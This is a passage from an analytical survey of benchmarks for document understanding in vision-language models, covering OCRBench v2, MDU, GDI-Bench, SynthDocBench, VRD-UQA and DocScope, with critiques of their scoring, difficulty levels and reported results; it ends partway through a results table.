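Because OCRBench v2 reuses public datasets, models may have trained on some of its material. Its developers therefore collected and labelled 1,500 new images, which they keep private. They report consistent trends and similar rankings on the public and private sets.

The change in score seems to differ between open and proprietary models, though. Of the 13 open models in the main English comparison, 12 scored lower on the private set. InternVL3-14B fell from 52.6 to 46.8 and dropped from first place to joint fourth. None of the five proprietary models lost more than 0.3 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 45.2 to 47.5. A likely explanation, as with the altered chart questions in the CharXiv paper, is that the open models had trained on more of the public source datasets, or on similar ones.

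Most models averaged below 50 when the benchmark appeared. In the March 2026 round of the private test, KDL Frontier had the best English average, 68.1, and TeleMM-2.0 had the best Chinese average, 66.2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 63.4 in English and 63.8 in Chinese. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026. Scores still varied widely between task groups. Most models scored around 90 on English field extraction, but none scored above 41 on English parsing.

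Comparing the English and Chinese averages can be misleading because the Chinese test has only five groups, with no referring, spotting or calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.4 in English and 59.8 in Chinese, but its English average on the five shared groups is 61.2.

### MDU: a separate score for each task

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) introduces MDU, which has 23,146 examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The documents come from a large crawl of public PDFs, and each example uses a different document. About 87 per cent of the examples show a single page, and the rest show two to five.

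A Qwen model wrote most of the instructions and reference answers. For 12 of the 13 tasks, native or near-native speakers checked 50 examples per task and language against the page images. They checked translation separately. The table below shows the share of reference answers they judged correct or acceptable with minor imperfections, and the scores of the best model, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Task | How MDU scores it | References accepted (%) | Best model |
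|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Edit distance | 97.6 | 80.6 |
| Markdown extraction | Edit distance after normalising | 97.2 | 88.5 |
| Layout extraction | F1 over the words inside each box | 96.0 | 61.1 |
| Named-entity extraction | F1 over the values found | 94.0 | 52.3 |
| Passage extraction | Shared runs of characters | 98.4 | 48.4 |
| Document type | Correct label | 96.4 | 83.8 |
| Subject domain | Correct label | 99.2 | 82.4 |
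| Questions on text | Share of reference words in the answer | 95.6 | 64.4 |
| Questions on tables | Matching numbers, with a tolerance | 97.2 | 70.7 |
| Questions on figures | Matching numbers, with a tolerance | 90.8 | 64.9 |
| Summarisation | Shared runs of characters | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| Summarisation with a constraint | Whether the summary meets the constraint | 93.2 | 78.6 |
| Translation | Shared runs of characters and words | – | 68.3 |

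The choice of measure matters in layout extraction because a third of the reference boxes are a single line of text, less than 2 per cent of the page's height. A model that marks the next line down gets an intersection over union (IoU) of 0, the same as one that marks the wrong end of the page. MDU instead compares the words inside the two boxes, so blank margins don't count. This change widened the range of scores from 0–35 to 0–61. It also lowered one model by four places in the ranking, because that model had gained by drawing one box where the question asked for three.

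Other measures are more lenient or stricter than they look. The score for questions on text ignores extra words, so a model can add several wrong candidates to the right answer without losing credit. Summaries are graded with overlap scores, which penalise good paraphrases, and no model in the study scored above 56.1 on them. A perfect average is therefore out of reach in practice, and there is no human score to show how well a careful reader would do.

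MDU also has a rule for when two models are too close to separate. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test of a given size would usually reveal. For two models that answer the same *n* questions, a standard approximation is

$$\text{minimum detectable difference} \approx 2.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the models' scores on each question, and the factor 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only one model is right on 20 per cent of the questions, *s* is about 0.45. The smallest detectable gap is then about 5.6 points with 500 questions and 12.5 points with 100.

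Gabburo and colleagues treat a result as fully reportable when this figure is below 5 points and as underpowered when it is between 5 and 10. They leave the two classification tasks out of their comparisons between languages because each task has only 500 examples, or about 100 per language.

The team tested 45 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 69.0, and only eight models reached 65. Size alone accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in average scores, while model family accounted for 85 per cent. Spreading the content over several pages lowered text extraction scores by an average of 15.3 points. The only proprietary model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 65.8 at a low reasoning setting, so MDU doesn't show what the strongest proprietary models can do.

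### Is document understanding one ability?

Correlations between task scores can help show whether MDU's 13 tasks measure one skill or several. The team calculated the correlation for each pair of tasks across the 45 models. The mean over the 78 pairs was +0.66, so models that scored high on one task usually scored high on others.

That could be because the tasks share particular skills or simply because some models are better at everything. To separate the two explanations, the team used partial correlation. For each pair of tasks, they took a model's average on the remaining tasks as its general quality, *g*. If *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the correlation between tasks *i* and *j*, and *r<sub>ig</sub>* and *r<sub>jg</sub>* are their correlations with general quality, then

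$$r_{ij \cdot g} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{ig}\,r_{jg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ig}^2)(1 - r_{jg}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation between two tasks, controlling for general quality, is the correlation between the errors that remain after predicting each task's scores from general quality. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.66 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.79 with general quality, their partial correlation is about 0.10. A model that does better than predicted on one task is then only slightly more likely to do better than predicted on the other.

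Across pairs of tasks in MDU, the mean correlation was +0.66, but the mean partial correlation was +0.09. The mean partial correlation was +0.38 for pairs within the same family, such as questions on tables and questions on figures, and +0.07 for pairs from different families.

Gabburo and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure separable skills. The drop to +0.09 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because if a single ability drove all 13 tasks and the rest were noise, removing that ability would leave roughly the same low correlation. The original mean correlation of +0.66 points to a large common component. With all tasks on the same scale, it implies that one shared dimension accounts for at least 69 per cent of the variation between models.

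The better evidence for separate skills comes from the correlation that remains within families and from models that depart sharply from the general pattern. Dots.ocr, a small model specialised in transcription, and Idefics3, a general model, had similar averages of 35.0 and 35.5. But Dots.ocr scored 75.6 on text extraction against 31.6 for Idefics3, and 0.9 on identifying document types against 42.8. Dots.ocr gave every answer in its own layout format regardless of the instruction, so its near-zero scores reflect a failure to follow instructions and don't show whether it could recognise document types such as letters and forms.

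"Document understanding" therefore seems to be a reasonable name for an ability that most general models have to varying degrees. But it is a poor guide to specialised models, and a buyer can't tell from an average which of two similar general models is better at a particular job.

### When a related model writes the references

Model-written references make a suite of this size affordable, but they may raise the scores of models that write in the same style. Nine of the ten best open models on MDU belong to the Qwen family, as does the model that wrote the references. That model averaged 67.4, behind two smaller Qwen models, and Gabburo and colleagues take this as a sign that similarity to the references doesn't decide the ranking. The family as a whole could still have an advantage, since related models may share a style.

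The team estimated that advantage with a regression that compared Qwen models with others of the same size. Qwen models were 7.8 points ahead on average and 16.0 points ahead on Markdown extraction, where formatting choices affect the score. Their mean advantage was 8.7 points on the tasks that compare the wording of an answer with a reference, but only 2.7 points on the two tasks that don't (4.9 on layout extraction and 0.5 on summarisation with a constraint).

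The 6-point difference suggests that shared style inflates the Qwen scores, but Qwen models may really be better at Markdown, and the comparison covers only two tasks. Having a model from another family write a second set of references would be a cleaner test.

Still, an effect of that size would be enough to change the leaderboard. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best open model from another family, is 3.6 points behind Qwen3.6-27B overall, but it averages 71.1 to Qwen's 69.9 on the two tasks less sensitive to style.

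The Qwen model's difficulty labels were also unreliable. Subject areas where it labelled more examples as hard were, if anything, slightly easier for the models tested.

### What English-only suites leave unknown

English was the best language for 34 of the 45 models on MDU, and German was the worst for 42. Average scores ranged from 50.6 in German to 55.7 in English, with French at 52.5, Italian at 53.3 and Spanish at 53.8. Larger models scored higher in all five languages, but the gap between a model's best and worst language stayed at around 5 points.

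Each language has its own documents, so some of the gap could come from differences between the documents. Legal documents, for example, make up 35.9 per cent of the Italian examples and 4.9 per cent of the English ones. Adjusting for subject area left the gap almost unchanged, but the documents may differ in other ways.

All five languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training data. *MosaicDoc* (Chen, Chen and Xue, 2025) makes a wider comparison, using newspapers and magazines in Chinese and English. The full collection has about 72,000 page images from 196 publishers and more than 600,000 questions written by language models. For testing, people corrected the questions and reading order for a random sample of 200 images.

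Newspapers are especially demanding because they average more than 3,500 tokens of text per image, and a line may be closer to the neighbouring column than to the next line of its own article. The table shows results for newspapers on a scale of 0 to 100, with English before the slash and Chinese after it. The question scores use the list version of ANLS, and the reading-order scores are F1.

| Model | Questions | Page text | Reading order |
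|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.5 / 59.8 | 87.9 / 66.6 | 87.9 / 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.0 / 44.8 | 34.5 / 39.6 | 50.9 / 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7 / 10.2 | 37.6 / 2.7 | 45.1 / 26.9 |

GPT-4o transcribed English page text slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Chinese, GPT-4o transcribed almost nothing correctly, while Qwen did slightly better than in English. English scores therefore can't predict whether a given model will do worse in another language, or by how much.

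Some of these failures have little to do with recognising characters. Chen and colleagues found that models often transcribed the start of a page correctly and then repeated the same text until they reached their output limit. On Chinese newspapers, Gemini mainly left text out. The lines it produced were in the right order 94.2 per cent of the time, but it recovered only 40.2 per cent of the reference sequence.

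The sample is small, and the paper's results contain some mistakes. For example, GPT-4o's overall score for questions on English magazines is higher than its score on any of the four question types that make it up. Differences of a few points mean little, but a gap as wide as 37.6 to 2.7 is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

For most of the world's languages, no suite tests a comparable range of skills. According to Gabburo and colleagues, the benchmark that covers the most languages, DocAtlas, includes 82 but concentrates on parsing. Its scores may show whether a model can transcribe a Thai contract, for example, but not whether the model can answer a question about the contract's terms.

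## Grading questions by difficulty

Grading questions by difficulty shows whether a model fails mainly on hard questions or equally often on easy and hard ones, which an average score can't show. A model that fails mainly on hard questions has probably reached the limit of its ability. One that fails equally often on both may not be following the required answer format, which a better prompt might fix.

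Grades are more useful if they record what makes a question hard. A model may fail on a newspaper because it can't follow the narrow columns, or it may read every word and then draw the wrong conclusion. GDI-Bench grades the difficulty of the page and the question separately to help distinguish these failures. SynthDocBench generates reports with controlled contents for the same purpose.

### GDI-Bench: one scale for pages, one for questions

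Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that DocVQA, VisualMRC and ChartQA each covered one domain and lacked difficulty grades. The first version of their benchmark, GDI-Bench, has about 1,900 images from nine kinds of document, with 2,989 test cases covering 19 tasks.

The visual scale runs from V0 to V2. V0 is plain text, such as headings and paragraphs. V1 covers books, slides, financial reports, magazines and academic papers, and V2 covers textbooks, exam papers, handwritten notes and newspapers. The reasoning scale runs from R0 to R2. R0 means transcribing everything, R1 means extracting a particular piece of information, and R2 means drawing an inference. Questions that depend on obscure knowledge count as harder reasoning. The table shows the number of cases for each combination of visual and reasoning level.

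| | V0: plain text | V1: five document types | V2: four document types |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: transcribe | 379 | 528 | 453 |
| R1: extract | 223 | 407 | 276 |
| R2: reason | 133 | 311 | 279 |

Each cell has its own kind of task. For a newspaper, an R0 task is to transcribe the page, an R1 task might be to find the editor's email address in the header, and an R2 task might be to work out what an article implies. Ideally, comparing cells along a row would show the effect of the page, and down a column the effect of the question.

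Most of the images come from OmniDocBench, and the team added documents of its own. For V0, the team cropped sections with simple layouts from larger pages. The reference answers for R0 are existing transcriptions or Markdown produced by the parsing pipeline MinerU. For R1 and R2, the team used GPT-4o to write questions and answers from each image and its Markdown. People also designed some rule-based tasks, such as finding a numbered question in an exam paper.

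The team then ran DeepSeek, a language model, on the questions without the documents. They discarded any it answered correctly, along with cases flagged as low quality, and annotators with PhD-level training checked the rest. This filter removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, but it also removes lucky guesses. With four options per question, random guessing on one attempt would eliminate about a quarter of the questions, even if they all required the document.

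The scoring rule depends on the reasoning level. R0 uses edit distance, R1 uses ANLS, and R2 mostly uses accuracy, because most of its questions are multiple-choice. The first version reports all the results as errors, where 0 is perfect. Its overall figures match an average weighted by the number of cases:

$$E = \frac{\sum n_{rv}\,e_{rv}}{\sum n_{rv}}$$

Here *n<sub>rv</sub>* is the number of cases at reasoning level *r* and visual level *v*, and *e<sub>rv</sub>* is the model's error on them. Since 1,360 of the 2,989 cases are at R0, transcription makes up about 46 per cent of the overall result.

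### Results from the first version

Newer models have replaced all the general models in this table. Each group of three figures gives the errors on V0, V1 and V2.

| Model | Overall | R2: reason | R1: extract | R0: transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDI-Model | 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.35 / 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.31 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.35 / 0.44 |
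| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.42 / 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.12 / 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.04 / 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.52 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.74 / 0.78 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 0.66 | 0.23 / 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.80 / 0.84 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o excels at reasoning but has limited visual ability. The claim about visual ability is plausible, since GPT-4o's R2 error rises from 0.12 on plain text to 0.68 on V2 pages. But GPT-4o was not the best reasoner at any visual level. Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL both had lower R2 errors on V0 and V1, and on V2 only Gemini had a higher error than GPT-4o.

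The top entry, GDI-Model, is the team's own version of the small open model InternVL3-8B, trained on roughly 196,000 examples. The team describes these examples as structurally aligned with the benchmark but drawn from diverse domains. Some of the training tasks, such as transcribing slices of newspaper pages and extracting exam questions by number, closely resemble those in the test.

GDI-Model has the same transcription error as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model about nine times its size. Its lead comes from extraction and reasoning, especially extraction from plain text, where its error is 0.14 and Qwen's is 0.41. Training on related material can greatly reduce errors. In a separate experiment, training a version of InternVL3-8B on newspaper headers reduced its error in extracting editors' names from 0.884 to 0.316. GDI-Model's first place is therefore good evidence that its training data is effective,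 but it doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model generally understands documents better than much larger ones.

InternVL3-8B's DocVQA score fell from 92.0 to 39.4 when training updated all of its parameters. Updating only a small set of parameters that had changed most in trial runs kept the score at 91.6.

### Whether the levels hold up

On transcription and reasoning, every model's error rises from V0 to V1 to V2, as intended. On extraction, however, all five models without the special training made larger errors on plain text (V0) than on V1 pages. GPT-4o's errors were 0.59 on V0, 0.40 on V1 and 0.58 on V2, so its error was highest on the pages meant to be easiest. With 223 and 407 cases at V0 and V1, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.07 between them.

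The second version, with 3,660 cases, shows the same pattern. It reports scores instead of errors, so higher is better. On extraction, GPT-4o scored 0.39 on V0, 0.71 on V1 and 0.57 on V2. All six untuned models scored lower on V0 than on V1. The test cases changed between versions, so these figures can't show whether GPT-4o improved.

A likely reason is that the questions change along with the pages. The extraction tasks on V0 may require longer passages or less obvious details than those on V1. WildDoc avoided this problem by using the same questions for clean and photographed copies of each page. In GDI-Bench, a difference between two cells in the same row could come from the pages, the questions or both.

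Comparisons down a column are harder still to interpret because the scoring rule changes too. An answer with 60 per cent of its characters wrong has an error of 0.6 under R0's rule and 1 under R1's, because ANLS gives no credit below its cut-off. On a four-option R2 question, blind guessing has an average error of 0.75. GPT-4o's errors on plain text are 0.04 for transcription, 0.59 for extraction and 0.12 for reasoning, but because the scoring rules differ, this does not establish that drawing an inference from a paragraph is much easier than copying a fact from it.

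The visual levels have a more basic inconsistency. The team says it put a document type in V2 if its edit distance on OmniDocBench was above 0.142. The lowest edit distances that any tool achieved there were 0.171 for newspapers, 0.168 for notes, 0.159 for exam papers and 0.102 for textbooks. Textbooks therefore belong in V1 under this rule, but GDI-Bench puts them in V2 with the other three types. Any cut-off between 0.071, the figure for magazines, and 0.102 would have put these four types in V2.

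Grading by document type also ignores differences between pages of the same type. A newspaper page with one headline and a large photograph is graded V2, while an academic page full of formulas is graded V1. OmniDocBench's labels would have allowed finer grades. Ouyang and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-72B's reading-order error rose from 0.066 on single-column pages to 0.145 with two columns, 0.204 with three and 0.394 on complex layouts.

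Levels defined by model errors also go out of date. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports errors between 0.020 and 0.115 for PaddleOCR-VL, a later parsing model, on text from the same nine document types. Newspapers, once the hardest type, had an error of 0.035. Under the 0.142 rule, V2 would be empty. The comparison overstates the improvement because the later test used cropped blocks of text, which removes the layout that makes newspapers difficult. Still, if models handle newspapers well, the benchmark needs a new definition of a hard page.

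High transcription errors on V2 are expected, because V2 consists of document types that software transcribed badly. The rise in reasoning errors is better evidence that these pages are harder, because reasoning errors were not used to set the levels.

### Was GDI-Bench the first?

Chen and colleagues describe their difficulty grading as a first, but their comparison table supports this claim against only five other benchmarks, including OCRBench v2, Fox and SEED-Bench-2-Plus. It omits DocVQA and DUDE, which had already sorted their questions into categories.

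Neither set of categories is ordered from easy to hard, though, so they are not difficulty grades. CharXiv comes closer by separating descriptive questions from reasoning questions, but it covers only charts and has no scale for visual difficulty. GDI-Bench can reasonably claim to be an early attempt to grade pages and questions together across many kinds of document, but not to have invented difficulty grading. It was also not the first dataset to cover more than one domain, since DUDE already did so by 2023.

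### Other ways to define difficulty

Some benchmarks grade difficulty by features of the page rather than by model errors. *ParseBench* (2026) scores each page's difficulty with a fixed rule based on crowded layouts, broken-up reading order, large pages, scans and corrupted text. Pages scoring 3 or less are easy and the rest are hard. The best parser led the next by 5.2 points on easy pages and 8.6 on hard ones, a difference that an overall average would not show. Version 1.6 of OmniDocBench also has a hard subset of structurally complex pages, according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026).

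Another method is to count the steps a question requires, as LongChart VQA does. *ChartAgent* gives each pair of chart and question two ratings of easy, medium or hard, one for the effort of interpreting the image and one for the effort of reasoning about it. These labels apply to individual examples, which avoids the problem GDI-Bench has with labelling whole document types.

People can also judge difficulty directly, but the questions they rate as hard aren't always the ones models get wrong. In *RIDE* (2025), the correlation between human difficulty ratings of maths problems and the accuracy of language models was about -0.52, where -1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Human labels are expensive to collect at scale, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out.

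Language models can label difficulty cheaply, but the evidence that they judge it well is weak. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, experts rated most questions at level 2 or 3 out of 5, while GPT-5 spread them almost evenly over levels 2 to 4. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a model rated questions that a language model had generated, and the correlation was only 0.089. This matters for document benchmarks because language models now write many of their questions.

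A more rigorous method infers difficulty from the answers of many models. *AutoJudger* (2025) applies the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, to multimodal language models. If a model has ability *a* and a question has difficulty *d*, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

When a model's ability *a* equals a question's difficulty *d*, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance falls to about 27 per cent if the question is one unit harder, and to 12 per cent if it is two units harder. A program finds the values of *a* and *d* that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. *AutoJudger* estimates difficulty with one group of models and tests another, so the models under test don't influence the difficulty estimates.

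Researchers can check whether estimated difficulty rises with the assigned level. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) did this for MATH-500, a set of maths problems with five human-assigned levels. The median estimated difficulty generally rose with the level, with exceptions including the easiest level in geometry.

The Rasch model gives each question a single difficulty, which implies that the same questions are hard for all models. On OmniDocBench, MinerU was much worse at handwritten notes than at newspapers, while the reverse was true of Qwen2-VL, so no single ranking of those pages by difficulty would fit both systems.

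A simpler check is to compare average scores at each level. *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on large engineering drawings, has medium and hard questions. All 11 models did worse on the hard ones, by 3.1 to 12.9 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, scored 56.6 per cent on the medium questions and 48.5 per cent on the hard ones. The hard questions are evidently harder on average, but we can't tell from these scores whether the drawings or the reasoning made them so. To find out, someone has to change one while keeping the other the same.

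### SynthDocBench: reports made to order

In real documents, possible causes of difficulty tend to occur together. A long annual report is likely to have more charts, denser tables and evidence spread over more pages. Verma and colleagues built SynthDocBench to separate these causes by varying length, layout, content type and question type independently.

A language model pipeline builds each report from a topic. It gathers information, writes the text and chooses one of six layouts, such as a magazine, a dashboard or an academic paper. It draws every chart from data that it also stores in a hidden record. The reference answers come from these records, so nobody has to read values off the finished page. The models under test see only images of the pages.

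The 200 reports average 51.1 pages, 16.7 charts and about 20,600 words. They come with 1,788 questions, divided almost equally between reading charts, combining charts with text, and combining two to four pieces of evidence. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 questions and accepted 96.

One of the easiest questions asks what percentage of AI-written text a detection program missed. The bar chart shows 74 per cent missed and 26 per cent identified. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the other value, 26, and GPT-4o answered 43, which appears nowhere on the chart. The last two answers are certainly wrong because the correct value is known exactly.

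The factors are less independent than the design suggests. In 60 per cent of cases the topic influences the choice of layout, and in the other 40 per cent the program picks one of the six at random. The chance of layout *a* for topic *t* is therefore

$$P(a \mid t) = 0.6\,P_t(a) + \frac{0.4}{6}$$

where *P<sub>t</sub>(a)* is the chance that the topic-based method chooses it. Every layout has at least a 6.7 per cent chance for every topic, but a strongly associated one can reach 66.7 per cent. Topic and layout can still go together.

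Length and layout are probably related too. The longest report has 91 pages, almost four times as many as the shortest, which has 24, but the highest word count is only 1.4 times the lowest. Most of the variation in page count must therefore come from charts, pictures and spacing, which depend partly on layout.

### Length, position and charts

Verma and colleagues graded the questions from L1 (reading one value) to L5 (the hardest) and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. They also grouped the chart-reading questions by whether the chart was in the first, middle or last third of the report's charts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

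| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 78.8 | 71.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 70.7 | 67.3 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 52.8 | 82.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.8 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 45.7 | 67.4 | 57.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.1 | 42.2 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 25.9 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 48.9 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
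| InternVL3-78B | 43.7 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 19.8 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 15.4 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 18.8 |

None of the eight models gets steadily worse towards L5, although the paper states that all except Gemini do. Seven of them scored lowest on L5, so it seems to be hard, but scores on the levels below it follow no consistent order. Five models did better on L4 than on L3, and GPT-5.4 had its lowest score on L1.

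One problem is that the levels overlap with the question types. For the six models with a full breakdown, the L1 scores are identical to the scores for reading a value from a chart, so L1 apparently contains only those questions. A model that is bad at reading exact values, like GPT-4o, will then score poorly on the level meant to be easiest. The paper also defines L5 as interpreting a visual feature, such as what a colour represents, but gives an L5 example that requires six statistics from several charts.

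The evidence for a position effect is mixed. Accuracy averaged over the eight models was 53 per cent for early charts, 47 for middle ones and 50 for late ones. The middle third was the hardest for five models, but each third has only about 200 questions, so most of these differences have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Qwen3.5-VL's drop of 18.5 points from early to middle clearly exceeds that margin, but Gemini's drop of 7.1 does not. Claude's drop of 11.7 points from early to late only just exceeds it.

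The paper's abstract reports a sharp decline in accuracy as documents get longer, but the results don't break accuracy down by length. DocTrace, which added irrelevant pages to real files, is still better evidence of such an effect.

Models scored much lower on SynthDocBench's chart questions than on ChartQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89.0 to 35.3 per cent, GPT-4o from 85.7 to 45.7, and Gemini from 88.5 to 75.9. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the long documents around the charts, but SynthDocBench also uses less familiar chart types and asks for exact values. Testing the models on the same charts without the surrounding reports would show how much of the drop comes from length.

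On questions that combine several pieces of evidence, GPT-4o got 79.8 per cent right from extracted text alone but only 36.0 per cent from page images. On chart questions, it got 29.7 per cent right from text and 45.7 per cent from images. GPT-4o could therefore reason through most of the multi-step questions once it had the text, and its main difficulty with these questions was getting the information out of the images. The text figures leave out 263 of the 1,788 questions because of processing failures, so the exact gap between text and image results is uncertain.

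The number of pages packed into each image affected accuracy more than position did. Gemini scored 36.9 per cent with one page per image, 72.5 with the default of five and 79.2 with ten. GPT-4o scored 37.4, 38.6 and 35.4 under the same conditions. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o, almost 34 points in the main results, disappeared with one page per image. Claude's accuracy rose from 31.4 to 42.2 per cent when the team removed a prompt instruction to answer in two to four sentences.

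### Whether artificial pages predict real ones

Controlling the pages is of little use if models behave differently on real documents. Verma and colleagues compared their results with published MMLongBench-Doc scores for the six models that had both. The rank correlation was 0.657, which they describe as moderate agreement. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 9 per cent of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

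Gemini 3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B on SynthDocBench but 12 points behind it on MMLongBench-Doc. Verma and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemini saw many charts in training similar to those in SynthDocBench, which were all drawn by a web browser. They recommend repeating the test with charts made by other software.

Artificial reports also lack many of the features that make real files difficult, such as crooked scans, handwritten corrections and tables that continue on the next page without their headings. SynthDocBench is therefore better for finding out why a model fails than for predicting how often it will fail on a company's own files. To explain failures reliably, a benchmark needs questions that differ between levels only in the factor under study. Neither SynthDocBench nor GDI-Bench has achieved this yet.

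## Testing whether the answer came from the document

Suppose a supplier called Harlow sends a customer called Finch an invoice for £500 of goods plus £100 of value added tax (VAT), a total of £600. A note at the bottom offers 20 per cent off the next order. The question is "What rate of VAT did Harlow charge?" The invoice doesn't show the rate, so a model has to divide 100 by 500 to get the answer, 20 per cent. The final answer can mislead in four ways.

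| What the model does | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls that 20 per cent is the standard British rate and ignores the amounts | 20% | 1 |
| Copies 20 per cent from the discount offer | 20% | 1 |
| Misreads £500 as £800, then divides correctly | 12.5% | 0 |
| Reads every amount correctly, then divides by the total of £600 | 16.7% | 0 |

The two models with full marks would probably fail on an invoice with a different rate. Of the two with no marks, a sharper image might help the one that misread the amount, but not the one that divided by the wrong number.

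### Removing the document or changing the question

The simplest test for memory and guessing is to ask the question without the document. GDI-Bench used such a test to discard questions, while *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result as a score. Its 15,000 questions, all written by people, cover 5,859 PDF files and are split equally among charts, tables and complex layouts. Without the document, no model scored above 21.4 per cent on the 1,452 test questions, and scores on tables were only 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. Most of the questions that models could guess were about charts, partly because some chart questions have only two possible answers.

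This test can miss guesses that depend partly on the page. For example, a model might recall the British VAT rate only after seeing the pound signs on Harlow's invoice.

Another approach is to keep the document but change the question so that the document no longer answers it. DUDE and MMLongBench-Doc already contain unanswerable questions, but *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (2025) makes them by altering answerable ones from DUDE and MP-DocVQA. In its benchmark, VRD-UQA, a program replaces a detail in the question with another of the same kind from the same document. It might change 2009 to 2011, or "figure" to "table". For the invoice, it could produce "What rate of VAT did Finch charge?" Finch is the customer, so a model that still answers 20 per cent has ignored part of the question.

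Many of the 2,176 altered questions still had an answer by accident. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check them against every page and kept the 593 it classified as unanswerable. Human reviewers found that about 97 per cent of these classifications were correct.

The models received one to three pages at a time and were told in the prompt that the question might have no answer. An altered question counted as detected only if the model replied "no answer" for every part of the document. The table shows detection rates in per cent for the average of 11 models and for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model overall.

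| Detail changed | DUDE, average | DUDE, Qwen | MP-DocVQA, average | MP-DocVQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | 37.0 | 92.9 | 27.3 | 56.5 |
| Dates and times | 32.9 | 63.8 | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| People, companies, products and so on | 42.0 | 79.0 | 26.9 | 51.5 |
| Places | 33.4 | 51.0 | 41.8 | 69.2 |
| Document structure | 12.3 | 21.5 | 25.4 | 52.9 |

The averages leave out OpenAI's o3 because its DUDE results look wrong. All eight of its main DUDE scores are exactly 2.5 points above GPT-4.1-mini's. One of them, 9.2 per cent of 15 questions, isn't a whole number of questions.

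Changes to document structure were the hardest to detect on both datasets. The paper also describes models as fairly resilient to changed numbers, but on MP-DocVQA the models detected these only slightly more often than changes to structure. Some groups of questions are very small, and Qwen's 92.9 per cent for numbers on DUDE appears to be 13 questions out of 14.

Models did worse when the substituted detail appeared on the page they were shown. The average share of correct "no answer" replies for individual pages fell from 71 to 59 per cent on DUDE and from 79 to 63 per cent on MP-DocVQA. Many models therefore seem to match words in the question with words on the page without checking how they relate.

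VRD-UQA tests only unanswerable questions, so a model that always replied "no answer" would get a perfect score. A model's score is useful only alongside its accuracy on the original questions.

### Asking for the evidence

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires models to show where they found their answers. A model receives a whole document, 51 pages on average. It has to list the evidence pages, draw boxes around the relevant regions, state the facts it read there and give a final answer. For Harlow's invoice, it would box the two amounts, state that the goods cost £500 and the VAT was £100, and answer 20 per cent.

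DocScope has 1,124 questions about 273 documents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and 13 people supplied the answers and marked the evidence. The team removed questions that leading models could answer without the document. A program checks the page numbers, while language models judge the regions, facts and answers. The answer judge's verdicts matched people's in 97.3 per cent of 150 cases. The region and fact checks cover only pages that the model identified correctly, so a missed page doesn't also count as a missed region.

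A chain of evidence is complete if the pages, regions and facts are all correct. The table shows overall accuracy, followed by the share of correct answers with a complete chain. The last column also includes correct answers whose only errors were in the boxes. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Complete chain | Pages and facts complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 14.0 | 58.0 |
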